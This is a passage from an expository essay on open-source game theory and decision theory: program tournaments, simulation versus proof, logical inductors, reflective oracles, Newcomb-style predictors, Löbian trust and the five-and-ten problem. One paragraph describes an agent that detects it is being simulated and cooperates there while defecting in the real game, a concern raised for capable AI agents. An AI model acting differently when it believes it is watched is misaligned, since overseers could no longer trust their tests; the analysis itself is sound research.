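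In other games, simulation can harm one or both players. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, it can only help the simulator, at the other player's expense. For an example where both lose, suppose a founder invites a partner into a profitable business, and the partner protects her share of the profits with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possibilities, and a wrong guess means jail, so the founder doesn't try. If he could easily simulate her choosing the password, he would steal the money. She would expect this and turn down the deal, so both would lose the profits.

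Simulating another player can hurt the simulator even when it uses no resources. In one game, he earns 2 points and the other player earns 1 if she knows he can't simulate her. If she expects him to simulate her before he acts, she can switch to an action to which his best reply gives him 1 point and her 2.

### Tournaments with visible code

Alex Mennen ran a prisoner's dilemma tournament on LessWrong in 2013. Each entry was a function in the programming language Scheme that received the opponent's source code and returned "C" or "D", and it played every other entry once. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries. Margaret Sy's program won with 39 points, ahead of entries with 38 and 36. All three ignored the opponent's code and chose at random, and the winner leaned towards defection. Each program played only 20 games, so the small gaps between these scores may well be luck.

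In the 2014 tournament on the same site, matches lasted several rounds and programs could simulate each other. DMRB, one of the joint winners, first simulated its opponent, under a time limit, playing against a program that never finishes. An opponent that tried to simulate this program would not finish in time, so DMRB classified it as a simulator and played tit for tat. Against other opponents, DMRB looked a few moves ahead for the most profitable play. Only three entries didn't simulate, and DMRB's author thought plain tit for tat would have done about as well.

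Filan took part in a later contest on Manifold, a prediction-market site. The entries were short JavaScript programs, and the organisers disqualified any that ran too long. Many searched the opponent's code for text that amounted to a promise to cooperate. Filan concedes that this doesn't quite make sense, since a program can contain the promise and still defect, but he thinks it was better than nothing for people who couldn't write a smarter program. Each person could enter three programs and bet on the winner. He realised afterwards that the best plan was to enter programs that cooperated with a likely winner and defected against everyone else, then bet on that winner.

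The leading programs in 2013 did not predict their opponents' behavior, DMRB used simulation, and many Manifold entries relied on an informal reading of the text. A contest with tight limits on length and running time leaves little room for a general proof search. Players can also submit prompts, which a language model interprets as programs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* mentions a small "open-prompt" prisoner's dilemma tournament.

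### Simulation compared with proof

Simulating another agent usually takes less computation than searching for a proof about what it will do. Two grounded FairBots with ε = 0.1 need about ten runs of a program a few lines long, which is far less work than a brute-force proof search. The difference is small only when a known proof fits the opponent.

A simulation takes at least as long as the opponent, however, and *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long running times as a weakness of the method. Proof can be much faster when a slow opponent has a simple structure. Suppose an opponent adds up all the numbers from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰ and cooperates if the total is even. A simulation would never finish, but the formula for the total gives a short proof that the opponent cooperates. Neither method works on the opponent that tries a trillion trillion inputs to SHA-256. If an opponent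 never halts, FairBot(k) eventually stops searching for a proof and defects, while grounded FairBot may run forever unless it has a time limit.

Simulation depends much less than proof does on how a program is written. Grounded FairBot treats two programs alike if they behave alike, even if one is too convoluted for a proof of reasonable length. It can also run a large neural network, although Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything useful about one may be impossible. But it lacks FairBot's guarantee against exploitation, because it sometimes cooperates without simulating its opponent.

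Simulating an opponent also works poorly if the opponent can tell that it is in a simulation. In the basic program game it can't, because a program receives the same input in a simulated run as in the real one. In practice, a program may be able to detect the simulation using a clock or a network connection. If it cooperates in the simulation and defects in the real game, grounded FairBot will cooperate every time and earn nothing. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulated agent can't detect the simulation or can't react to it, and they warn that this may become harder to ensure as AI agents grow more capable.

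A proof can cover every clock reading and network message that an opponent might receive. If the opponent defects on any of them, there is no valid proof that it always cooperates, so an agent that requires such a proof will defect. But proof and simulation both fail if the opponent's owner provides false source code or changes the program after sharing it.

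## When the program being predicted also predicts the predictor

Proof and simulation work best on an opponent whose action doesn't depend on the forecast. When the opponent reads the forecast and reacts to it, there may be no correct forecast, however much computing time the forecaster has.

### A program that defies its forecast

In each round, a forecaster announces a probability q that a *contrarian* program will output 1. The program reads q, then outputs 1 if q is below one half and 0 otherwise. It is essentially a repeated version of the inverter that ruled out computable coherent probabilities.

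As before, the right figure is 100% whenever she announces less than 50% and 0% otherwise, so she is always off by at least 50 percentage points.

Her forecasts can still look well calibrated over many rounds. Suppose she alternates between giving a 49.9% and a 50.1% chance that the program will output 1, and it outputs 1 after every 49.9% and 0 after every 50.1%. If both forecasts are grouped as "about 50%", her calibration is perfect, because the program outputs 1 half the time. Grouping them separately gives frequencies of 100% and 0%, and someone who noticed this could win every bet against her.

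### Why the price settles at the threshold

A logical inductor meets the same difficulty in sentences about its own prices. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below p", where p is a fixed threshold between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

Pₙ(χₙ) → p,

and call the result *paradox resistance*. For the contrarian program, whose threshold is one half, the price approaches 50 cents.

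When p = 0.8, a price of 70 cents on day n makes χₙ true, so anyone who bought a share gains 30 cents. A price of 90 cents makes χₙ false, so anyone who sold a share keeps the 90 cents. If the price were at least 10 cents away from 80 on infinitely many days, a trader could therefore win at least 30 cents on each of them, which a logical inductor doesn't allow.

This argument allows the price to be very close to 80 cents, where traders have to stop trading. Their orders may change only gradually with the price, so a trader who buys at 79 cents and sells at 81 must order almost nothing at some price in between. Without this rule, a trader could buy whenever the price was below 80 cents and sell whenever it was 80 cents or more. She would gain at least 20 cents a day whatever the price, and no logical inductor could exist.

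For large n, the price may be 79.9999 cents or 80.0001, and whether χₙ is true depends on those last digits. If a fast rule could pick out infinitely many days on which the price would end up just below the threshold, a trader could buy on those days for about 80 cents and collect $1 each time. If a rule could pick out days on which the price would end up just above, she could sell for about 80 cents and owe nothing. So no fast rule can distinguish the side on which the price falls from the toss of a coin that lands "below" 80% of the time. The price isn't random, though, and anyone with enough time to compute it precisely enough can tell whether χₙ is true.

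Such sentences also limit how far an inductor should trust its later prices. Let ψ be true exactly when the inductor's price for ψ on some later day is below 50 cents. Given that the later price is 50 cents or more, ψ is false, so the inductor should give ψ a probability near 0 instead of deferring to that price. Given only that the later price is extremely close to 50 cents, it gives ψ a probability of about 50%. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore state their self-trust theorem with conditions that take effect gradually near the boundary.

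### Two players who predict each other

In *matching pennies*, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Alice wins a dollar if the choices match, and Bob wins it if they differ. If Bob can predict that Alice will play heads, he plays tails. If she can predict that, she plays tails as well, and so on. None of the four combinations is possible if both players predict accurately, because the loser would have switched.

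Now suppose Alice and Bob play every day and both consult the same logical inductor. Alice plays heads when the price of "Bob plays heads" is above 50 cents, and Bob plays heads when the price of "Alice plays heads" is below 50 cents. If the price of "Bob plays heads" were 60 cents or more on infinitely many days, Alice would play heads on those days, and the inductor would learn to price "Alice plays heads" near $1. Bob would then play tails, and the inductor would learn to price "Bob plays heads" near zero, which contradicts the assumption that its price was at least 60 cents. The same reasoning rules out prices that stay below 50 cents by a fixed margin, so both prices approach 50 cents.

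That result depends on the players sharing one forecaster. Economists have mostly studied players who hold their own beliefs and learn by watching each other.

### Learning from play

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a theorem about two players who predict each other in an endlessly repeated game. Each starts with a probability distribution over the other's possible strategies, updates it by Bayes' theorem, and always acts optimally given the result. If each gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is using, each learns to predict the other's play, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by switching alone). Kalai and Lehrer called this positive probability a *grain of truth*.

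The condition is hard to meet because each player's real strategy depends on her beliefs about the other. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) recounts a case where it holds. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player believes the other will cooperate until either some unknown day arrives or someone defects, and will then defect for good. A player who expects defection to begin on day 100 does best to start on day 99. That plan is one of the strategies the other player considered possible, so the beliefs are consistent.

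Mutual prediction is harder in matching pennies. Suppose Alice and Bob each believe that the other is tossing a coin with an unknown, fixed bias, and initially consider every bias equally likely. After Bob plays heads in six of ten rounds, Alice puts the chance of another head at 7/12, so if she wins by matching him, she plays heads for certain. Each player has a single best choice unless the other's counts of heads and tails are equal. Neither is tossing a coin, so each uses a strategy to which the other assigned zero probability.

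In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) showed that the problem extends well beyond coin-tossing beliefs. His theorem concerns players who optimise given their beliefs, and whose beliefs meet a diversity condition he calls *neutrality*. Roughly, a player who takes a strategy seriously must also take its simple variants seriously, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. In many infinitely repeated games, each of these players will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played.

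Matching pennies shows how the conflict arises. Suppose Alice's best plan is a definite rule R, which picks heads or tails after every possible history, and Bob's beliefs would let him learn to predict R. Diversity then requires that Alice's beliefs would let her learn to predict R's twin, which always picks the opposite. If Bob played the twin, she would learn to predict it and start to win. But R never matches its twin, so she would lose every round by following R. R therefore can't be her best plan. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalises the result by showing that, in a large class of games, no beliefs can be learnable, consistent and diverse at once.

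One way around the problem is to require only that players be able to learn optimal play, rather than every strategy in the set they consider. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) shows that this is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games, where players want to match each other's actions.

### When players don't know each other's payoffs

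Nachbar's theorem leaves open whether some cleverer way of forming beliefs would work. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show that in certain games no learning rule lets rational players learn to predict each other.

They start from a game of matching pennies with unusual prizes. If Alice and Bob both choose heads, he buys her an ice cream cone, and if both choose tails, he buys her a milkshake. If their choices differ, she buys him a coke or a bag of chips. Each knows their own preferences among the prizes but not the other's. Suppose first that neither looks beyond the current round.

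For both to predict well, at least one must be randomising, since no pair of definite choices survives good prediction. A rational player randomises only when the two choices are worth exactly the same to him. If Bob thinks Alice will play heads with probability 0.127, this requires

0.127 × u(buy cone) + 0.873 × u(eat chips) = 0.127 × u(drink coke) + 0.873 × u(buy shake),

where u measures how much he likes each outcome. After ten rounds there are only finitely many histories he could have seen, so there are only finitely many forecasts he could hold. If nature drew his tastes from a continuous range, the chance that they satisfy any of those equations exactly is zero. So he plays heads or tails for certain, and so does she, and at least one of them has made a bad forecast.

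The full theorem covers players who plan ahead in a two-player zero-sum game where every equilibrium gives every action positive probability. A small random amount, drawn once from a continuous distribution, changes each payoff, and each player knows only their own payoffs. Both players are perfectly rational and learn only from observed actions. For almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared gap between forecast and real probabilities doesn't go to zero. Play also fails to come close to a Nash equilibrium.

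The proof is longer for patient players because they could signal to each other through patterns of play. Foster and Young show that if both players forecast well, there must be a long stretch of rounds in which neither can expect to gain much. Both must then randomise throughout the stretch, which again requires payoffs that satisfy an exact equation.

An observer may still be able to forecast the players' average behavior well, even though the players themselves would be wrong about the next round. In games like matching pennies, if each player assumes that the other will keep playing heads as often as in the past and chooses the best reply, the long-run frequencies of their moves approach the equilibrium.

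### Reflective oracles

Another way out is to give the players a common source of answers about one another. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an *oracle* that takes a program M and a fraction p, and reports whether the chance that M outputs 1 is above p. M may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer "yes" if the chance is above p and "no" if it is below p. If the chance equals p, the oracle may choose its answer at random.

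An oracle that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs wouldn't be enough, because it couldn't generally predict programs that consult it. A *reflective* oracle also covers those programs, and it avoids contradiction because it is allowed to randomise.

Suppose the contrarian program asks the oracle whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above one half, then does the opposite of the answer. If the chance were above one half, the oracle would answer "yes" and the program would always output 0, making the chance zero. If it were below one half, the oracle would answer "no" and the program would always output 1. So the chance is exactly one half, and the oracle must answer "yes" half the time. There is no contradiction, because the oracle never states a number that the program could make false. Other programs can still estimate the chance as closely as they like by asking the oracle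 whether it is above each of a series of thresholds.

Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists for all programs at once. A slightly stronger version handles programs that may never halt. Its answers about a program are consistent with some value between the chance that the program outputs 1 and the chance that it doesn't output 0, so they don't reveal whether the program halts.

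In matching pennies, let a be the chance that Alice plays heads and b the chance that Bob does. Heads wins for Alice with probability b and tails with probability 1 − b. To choose, she writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of heads − value of tails + 1)/2 = (b − (1 − b) + 1)/2 = b.

Alice asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, and plays heads if the answer is "yes". Bob wins with heads when Alice plays tails, so the corresponding program for him outputs 1 with probability 1 − a, and he asks the oracle the same question about it.

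If b is above 1/2, the oracle answers "yes" to Alice, so a = 1. Bob then plays tails, so b = 0, which is a contradiction. If b is below 1/2, then a = 0 and Bob plays heads, so b = 1, which is also a contradiction. So b = 1/2. If a differed from 1/2, Bob would have one best choice and b would be 0 or 1, so a = 1/2 as well. Each player wins half the time, and all the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

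Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium arises from some reflective oracle. Each player here treats the other as one more program in her environment, whereas game theorists usually list the players separately from the world they act in.

However, sharing an oracle also ensures that the players agree on which equilibrium they are in. Suppose both players win when the pennies match. Under one reflective oracle both play heads, under another both play tails, and under a third both toss fair coins. If Alice used the first oracle and Bob the second, each would confidently predict a match, but their pennies would never match.

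### A grain of truth for a large class of strategies

In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein used reflective oracles to address the grain-of-truth problem. They considered the class of all strategies that a program with access to one reflective oracle can carry out. This class includes every strategy that an ordinary program can carry out, and players can assign some probability to each strategy in it.

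The hard part is to show that the best reply to such beliefs also belongs to the class. A program can estimate the value of each action ever more closely, but if two actions are exactly equal in value, its estimates can never confirm this. The program can instead ask the oracle to compare the two actions, as Alice did. When the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either choice is optimal. This also avoids the conflict with Nachbar's argument, which relied on a definite rule R and its twin, because the twin of a rule that flips a fair coin also flips a fair coin. A definite best reply always exists, but it may lie outside the class.

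Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 work did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. That work dealt with players who don't know what game they are in, and used *Thompson sampling* instead of strict optimisation. A player using this method picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes her try things that a strict optimiser might avoid as too dangerous.

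Their 2025 paper covers both known and unknown games. If the payoffs are computable, and players who know their own payoffs hold beliefs over the whole class and optimise strictly, their play eventually comes close to that of an approximate equilibrium. If the game is unknown, the probability that Thompson samplers play this way approaches 1. This doesn't contradict Foster and Young, who draw payoffs at random from a continuous range. Such a draw almost never produces a computable number, because there are only countably many of them.

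The strategies are also *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can approach them in the limit, but nobody can tell how close it has come. The theorems don't limit how long play can take to settle down. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that their account of equilibrium is natural only insofar as a common oracle is natural. This seems to be the account's weakest point when applied to rivals who have never met, since they would need to agree on an oracle before using it to predict each other.

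### Newcomb's problem

Reflective oracles give the players equal computing power. When one player can compute much more than the other, it may do worse because of that advantage. The standard example is a variant of *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb.

A reliable predictor has prepared two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

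| | Predicted: opaque box only | Predicted: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes opaque box only** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whichever choice was predicted, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking one. But if the predictor is right with probability r whichever choice the agent makes, agents who take one box average $1,000,000 × r, and agents who take both average $1,000,000 × (1 − r) + $1,000. Taking one box therefore earns more on average whenever r is above 0.5005.

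Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper defended taking both boxes, arguing that the contents are already fixed and that if a predictor rewards irrational people, they will end up richer. The dispute matters less to someone who must write a program for the predictor to read, because she can compare what different programs earn, and a program that reliably takes one box earns the million.

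### When the agent simulates the predictor

In 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a variant now called *agent simulates predictor*. The predictor has the agent's source code but little computing time. Suppose it searches for a proof, at most a million symbols long, that the agent will take only the opaque box, and fills the box if it finds one. The agent has enough time to run the whole search itself, and its program works as follows.

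1. It runs the predictor's program and learns whether the opaque box is full.
2. It treats that result as a fixed fact. If the box is full, one box is worth $1,000,000 and both are worth $1,001,000. If it is empty, one box is worth nothing and both are worth $1,000.
3. It takes both boxes, since they are worth more in either case.

The agent's program takes both boxes whatever step 1 shows. So there is no valid proof that it takes only one, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A simpler program that took only the opaque box without computing anything would have earned $1 million, because the predictor could easily prove what it would do.

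The agent went wrong by treating the prediction as fixed while the prediction depended on how the agent would respond to it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that a predictor can steer an agent by choosing among the predictions that would come true, but that the agent chooses its pattern of responses in the first place. Here there are four patterns:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Result |
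|---|---|---|
| takes one | takes one | $1,000,000 |
| takes both | takes both | $1,000 |
| takes one | takes both | $1,000,000 or $1,000, since either prediction would be right |
| takes both | takes one | $0, since no proof exists and the agent then takes the empty box |

In the third row, Löb's theorem implies that the agent gets the million if the predictor's search is long enough, much as it implies that two FairBots cooperate. The first row is safer because it works with any competent predictor.

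### Four remedies

The most direct remedy is to choose the pattern before running the predictor and then stick to it. Wei Dai proposed a general version of this in 2009, called *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent should do whatever would have seemed wisest before it learned anything. An agent that follows this theory picks the first row and gets the million.

It is hard to say when "before" is. An agent that commits after a second's thought may not have noticed that there is a predictor, while one that thinks for an hour may already have worked out the prediction. Demski and Garrabrant add that the earlier self must foresee every possible situation and choose among far more options than the later self would. The agent would therefore have to do the hardest calculation when it has the least information. For example, ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 possible combinations, and even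 with only two actions there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign an action to each combination.

The agent could also refuse to simulate predictors. This avoids the problem here but loses money elsewhere. For example, if a predictor fills the box for everyone, an agent that reads the predictor's code should take both boxes and collect the extra $1,000. The agent has to analyse predictors before it can know which ones are safe to simulate.

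Learning from experience also fails, though it seems more promising. Suppose an agent plays many times and normally takes one box, but takes both in a random 1% of rounds as an experiment. The predictor can't foresee the random choices, so it keeps filling the opaque box. Each experiment earns $1,001,000 and each normal round earns $1,000,000, so the agent concludes that taking both boxes is better and changes its habit. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty. Normal rounds now earn $1,000 and the occasional experiment with one box earns nothing, so the agent's data still support taking both.

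Demski and Garrabrant make the same point with a security guard who considers stealing. He may profit from a theft that nobody could predict, but an employer who can see that he normally steals won't hire him. Random trials therefore measure the results of an action when nobody expects it.

A more ambitious remedy would have the agent ask what the predictor would have done if the agent's own program had a different output. On this view, an agent has complete control over an exact copy of itself and less control over a rough model of itself. But nobody has said exactly how much control the agent loses as the resemblance weakens, and a predictor that searches for short proofs hardly resembles the agent. Once the agent has computed that the box is empty, it must also reason from a supposition it knows is logically impossible. Demski and Garrabrant list how to reason from such suppositions among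 the major open problems of decision theory.

When an agent knows a problem's rules in advance, fixing its response first is the best of the four approaches. But none of them specifies how much a general-purpose agent should compute before it commits.

### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

A weak predictor could predict the box-taking agent because it needed to know only one thing about it. The same is often true of agents far more capable than the person predicting them. A beginner playing a chess champion can be almost sure she will lose, although she can't predict the champion's moves.

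A player weaker than the champion must be unsure of the champion's moves. If she could work out, within the time on her clock, every move the champion would make in her place, she could play those moves herself and would be just as strong.

Her confidence about the result comes from a different source. Under the Elo system for rating chess players, a player rated d points above her opponent has an expected score of

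1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts one half. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and 800 points gives about 0.99. The formula needs only the players' past results.

These two beliefs are consistent under the ordinary laws of probability. Suppose the beginner sees five plausible moves for the champion and gives each a 20% chance. The champion's chance of winning is the sum, over the five moves, of the chance that he chooses the move times the chance that he wins given that choice. If he has a 99% chance of winning whichever move he chooses, his overall chance is also 99%. His choice matters to these estimates because it is evidence about the move. If the beginner had thought of giving up her queen, she would have called it a blunder, but when the champion gives up his, she should suspect a trap. A logical inductor treats its own later prices in a similar way.

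Demski and Garrabrant use the term *Vingean reflection* for reasoning about an agent that one trusts to pursue a goal but whose exact actions one cannot predict. For example, someone planning a drive to a new city chooses the roads in advance but leaves the steering to her later self.

An observer who knows a capable agent's goal can usually predict that it will do at least as well as the best plan she can find. If she sees a way for a chess champion to force checkmate, she should expect him to win, though perhaps with different moves. She can also rule out whatever the rules forbid. She can predict much less about side effects, such as which pieces will be left on the board, because these depend on which moves he plays.

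The forecast fails if she has the goal wrong. A champion who wants a child to win will lose on purpose, and greater skill will help him do so. The forecast also fails if the game leaves no room for skill. Even the most capable agent wins half the time at matching pennies against someone who tosses a fair coin.

An agent handing its work to a stronger successor may want more assurance than a good track record. It can't check every future decision, so it would like a general proof that whatever the successor proves to be safe is safe. If both reason from the same axioms, this means proving □X → X for every such claim X. By Löb's theorem, the agent can do this only for claims it can already prove. Demski and Garrabrant call this the *Löbian obstacle*. The agent could trust a successor that used weaker axioms, but then the axioms would get weaker with each handover.

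Trust without any such reason causes a different problem. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each morning it trusts its later self to press the button, so it waits, and it never presses the button.

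## Uncertainty about one's own source code

The agent that never presses the button makes a bad forecast about itself, and would do so even if it had read its own code. Most programs, like people, haven't read their own code, and this puzzled cousin_it in *Three questions about source code uncertainty*. The replies addressed all three questions.

### Whether a person has source code

The easy answer to the question "Am I uncertain about my own source code?" is yes. One commenter argued that someone who knew her own source code could immediately run her mind on a big enough computer, which nobody can do. Knowing only that some program would behave as she does isn't enough, just as knowing that a program runs on Java isn't enough to know its code.

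Other commenters objected that people may have no source code. An engineer can copy a program from one computer to another because the program is separate from the circuits, but brains may have no such separation. One commenter asked whether neuron growth and serotonin release would count as part of the code, since a mind changes along with its "hardware".

The best reply is to define source code as any computable mathematical description of a thing. Operators programmed early computers by moving plugs on a board. The plugboard was both hardware and software, but we can still predict what the machine will compute from a description of its wiring. By the same standard, a description of a person should include serotonin if it affects what the person does. This reply assumes that a computer could in principle calculate the physics of a brain. Its defender said that the known laws of physics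 allow this, though not efficiently, while an opponent called it an untested hypothesis. A simulation can predict a plane's path without flying, so the opponents' point that simulated planes don't fly doesn't rule out a description that only has to predict behaviour.

A person can be shown to have a finite description without appealing to physics. Someone who can exchange at most n bits with the outside world can have at most 2ⁿ different conversations, so a finite table could list her reply at every point in each of them. For n = 1,000, the table would need about 10³⁰¹ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the description exists mathematically but nobody could ever write it down.

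A few commenters thought people already partly know their own code. One wrote that if you can reliably say what you would do in hypothetical situations, you know how you function. Others replied that people often act differently from how they expect. For example, someone may dislike a stranger because her perfume reminds him of an unpleasant experience, and never find the cause by examining his thoughts. So people know something about their source code, but are still uncertain about it in ways that matter for prediction.

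### What kind of uncertainty it is

Several commenters called a person's uncertainty about her own source code empirical, which fits the usual definitions well. She could in principle learn her code, but no scanner can yet record large numbers of neighbouring neurons individually as they fire. If she had a complete scan, she could look up any detail in it and still not know everything it implies about her behaviour, but that remaining uncertainty would be logical.

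Some of the uncertainty is logical even before the scan. A person remembers much of what she has done, but one commenter noted that she can't work out which programs would have produced that behavior. The commenter compared her to someone who wants to know the millionth digit of pi but can't reliably count to ten.

Even if she could work this out, many programs would still fit everything she has done so far and differ only in situations she has never met. The same commenter called this remaining uncertainty indexical, because copies of her in different possible worlds could be running different programs. But if only one of those worlds is real, which one is an empirical question. The uncertainty would be indexical if the laboratories in Oslo and Lima were running two different programs that had had identical experiences so far. Again, no inventory would tell her which one she is. She would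 find out by seeing what she did the first time she met a situation in which the two programs act differently.

Another commenter proposed a distinct kind of uncertainty, called "introspective", and linked it to a measure of intelligence the commenter had defined elsewhere on the forum. The measure scores a program by how well things would go, on average, if the agent's builder chose that program. It takes three nested averages. The outermost is over the programs the builder might herself be running, which represents introspective uncertainty. The other two are over the worlds the agent might be in, which the commenter calls indexical uncertainty, and over the logical facts that nobody has worked out.

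A separate average doesn't show that the uncertainty is of a different kind. The commenter's formula assigns higher probabilities to shorter programs the builder might have, and anyone could do the same for an unknown program in a sealed box. The difference is that the builder's unknown program is also doing the reasoning, so it can react to its own forecasts about itself. This makes the third question harder than it looks.

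### A forecast in two parts

When cousin_it asked how to handle the uncertainty correctly, one commenter replied, "Handle to what end?" The most basic purpose is to predict one's own actions. Suppose an agent will receive an offer tomorrow. It gives probability 0.7 to running program A and 0.3 to running program B. It hasn't worked out what either program would do with the offer, but from the two texts it estimates that A would accept with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.2. Its probability of accepting is then

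0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

This splits the problem into an empirical part, which program the agent is running, and a logical part, what that program does. The agent can refine its estimate of which program it is running by observing itself. If it accepts the offer, the probability that it runs A rises to 0.63/0.69, or about 0.91. If it then gets a new offer for which its estimates of acceptance are again 0.9 for A and 0.2 for the other program, it predicts that it will accept with probability about 0.84. For the logical part, it could use a heuristic estimate or a logical inductor.

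The calculation assumes that making the forecast doesn't affect what the agent does. Now suppose that program A reads the forecast f and accepts with probability 0.9 − f/2, while B ignores it. If the agent forecasts 0.69, its chance of accepting falls to about 0.45. A correct forecast has to allow for its own effect, so

f = 0.7 × (0.9 − f/2) + 0.3 × 0.2,

which gives f = 0.69/1.35, or about 0.51.

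If the program reacts abruptly, as the contrarian program does, there may be no correct forecast. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example called the *Simplified Adversarial Offer*. The agent chooses between a guaranteed half point and a gamble. The gamble pays 1 point if the agent's program, run on this same problem, takes the half point, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the agent knows every logical truth, including which option it will take, and always takes the more valuable one. If it is going to take the half point, the gamble is worth 1, so it takes the gamble instead. If it is going to take the gamble, the gamble is worth nothing, so it takes the half point. No agent can fit this description, even though the problem is well defined.

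A commenter in the thread expected the same difficulty to break the rules of probability. The probability that A and B are both true can be calculated by two routes, as P(A) × P(B given A) or as P(B) × P(A given B). The physicist Richard Cox's well-known argument for the laws of probability requires different routes like these to give the same answer. They give different answers if A is the claim "I am calculating this by the first route". An agent that takes the first route finds that A is certain and gets P(B given A), while an agent that takes the second finds that A is false and gets 0.

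This doesn't seem fatal to me, because the two answers come from different runs of the program and each is right for its own run. But it means an agent can't treat its calculations as if they took place outside the world they describe.

### How a program can have its own text

We might hope to avoid these difficulties by giving the agent its source code. We can always do this with the trick that lets an inverter contain its own text. The logician Stephen Kleene published the general result, the *recursion theorem*, in 1938. Whatever we want a program to do with its own text, some program does it.

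Let G be any program that takes two inputs, a text and some data x. We want a program E that, given x, does what G would do if given E's own text and x. If q is a program with two inputs, write q[r] for the program we get by fixing its first input as the text r. Producing q[r] is a mechanical piece of editing. Then:

1. Write a program D that takes a text q and data x, constructs the text of q[q], and runs G on that text and x.
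2. Let E be D[D].
3. Given x, E runs D on D's own text and x. So D constructs the text of D[D], which is E, and runs G on E's text and x.

E avoids an endless regress by storing only the text of D and using it to construct the rest of itself.

The theorem gives a program access to its own text but not to its output. If the program runs that text to predict its output, it gets stuck in the same loop as the two shops' pricing programs. The theorem also doesn't help an agent that finds a file labelled "your source code", since the file could be out of date or belong to another agent. Demski and Garrabrant add that even an agent with perfect knowledge of its code can't be certain about the hardware that runs it.

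### The five-and-ten problem

Knowing one's code can also lead to a bad choice in a very simple problem. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows both its own code and the rule by which the world pays it. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form

"if I take the 5, I get x dollars, and if I take the 10, I get y dollars",

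where x and y may be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. One would expect it to find no such proof and leave with ten dollars.

If the agent searches long enough for proofs, it takes the 5. Let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the 10, I get 0 dollars". If the agent finds a proof of P, it takes the 5 and gets 5 dollars, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the 10, and in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. So a proof of P would make P true. The agent's axioms can establish this, so by Löb's theorem they prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

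The proof is valid and P is true, but the agent mistakenly treats "if I take the 10, I get 0 dollars" as information about what the 10 is worth. The statement is true only because the agent won't take the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof a *spurious proof*. More thinking won't correct the mistake, because the proof will pass every check the agent makes.

One could object that the example is unfair because this agent takes the 10 only if its search fails. A fairer agent would try short proofs first and take whichever bill the first useful proof supports. In this simple world it takes the 10, because there are very short proofs that it gets whatever it takes. But if we replace the payment rule with one that pays the same amounts through a much more complicated calculation, the legitimate proofs get longer. The spurious ones hardly change, because they don't go through the calculation,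 so the agent may find one of them first.

The problem remains when the agent uses probabilities. If the agent is certain that it won't take the 10, the probability of any payoff given that it takes the 10 is 0/0, which is undefined. A little uncertainty makes this probability defined, but it can still mislead the agent. In another example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent almost always takes the left-hand path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would probably do other harmful things too. Suppose the right-hand path is worth 10 points and the left-hand path 5, but the damage would lose the agent 100 points. The agent then values going right at −90, so it goes left and never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate.

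To get that evidence, an agent could sometimes act at random, or do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. Either way, it stays uncertain about its next action, which blocks the spurious reasoning. But it learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably, which can mislead it when others are predicting its actions, as with the security guard who considers stealing.

People offered a choice between five and ten dollars seem to take the ten without trouble. A person who is asked what would happen if she took the five may give an absurd answer, such as "I'd have to be blind", but she still sees that she would have less money. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that people make this decision in a way that nobody yet understands.

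### Why an agent may have to decide in order to find out

The physicist Seth Lloyd argued in *A Turing Test for Free Will* (2012) that a decider often can't foresee its decision even if it knows everything about itself. His argument applies the time-limited inverter to choices. No program can predict every decider's decision in far fewer steps than the decider needs, because it would fail on a decider that runs that program and does the opposite. The reasoning behind Turing's theorem also shows that no general method can determine whether a decider will ever reach a decision.

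Lloyd thinks people feel free when they choose, whether or not physics determines what they do, because they don't know what they will decide until they have thought it through. In general, there is no faster way to find out.

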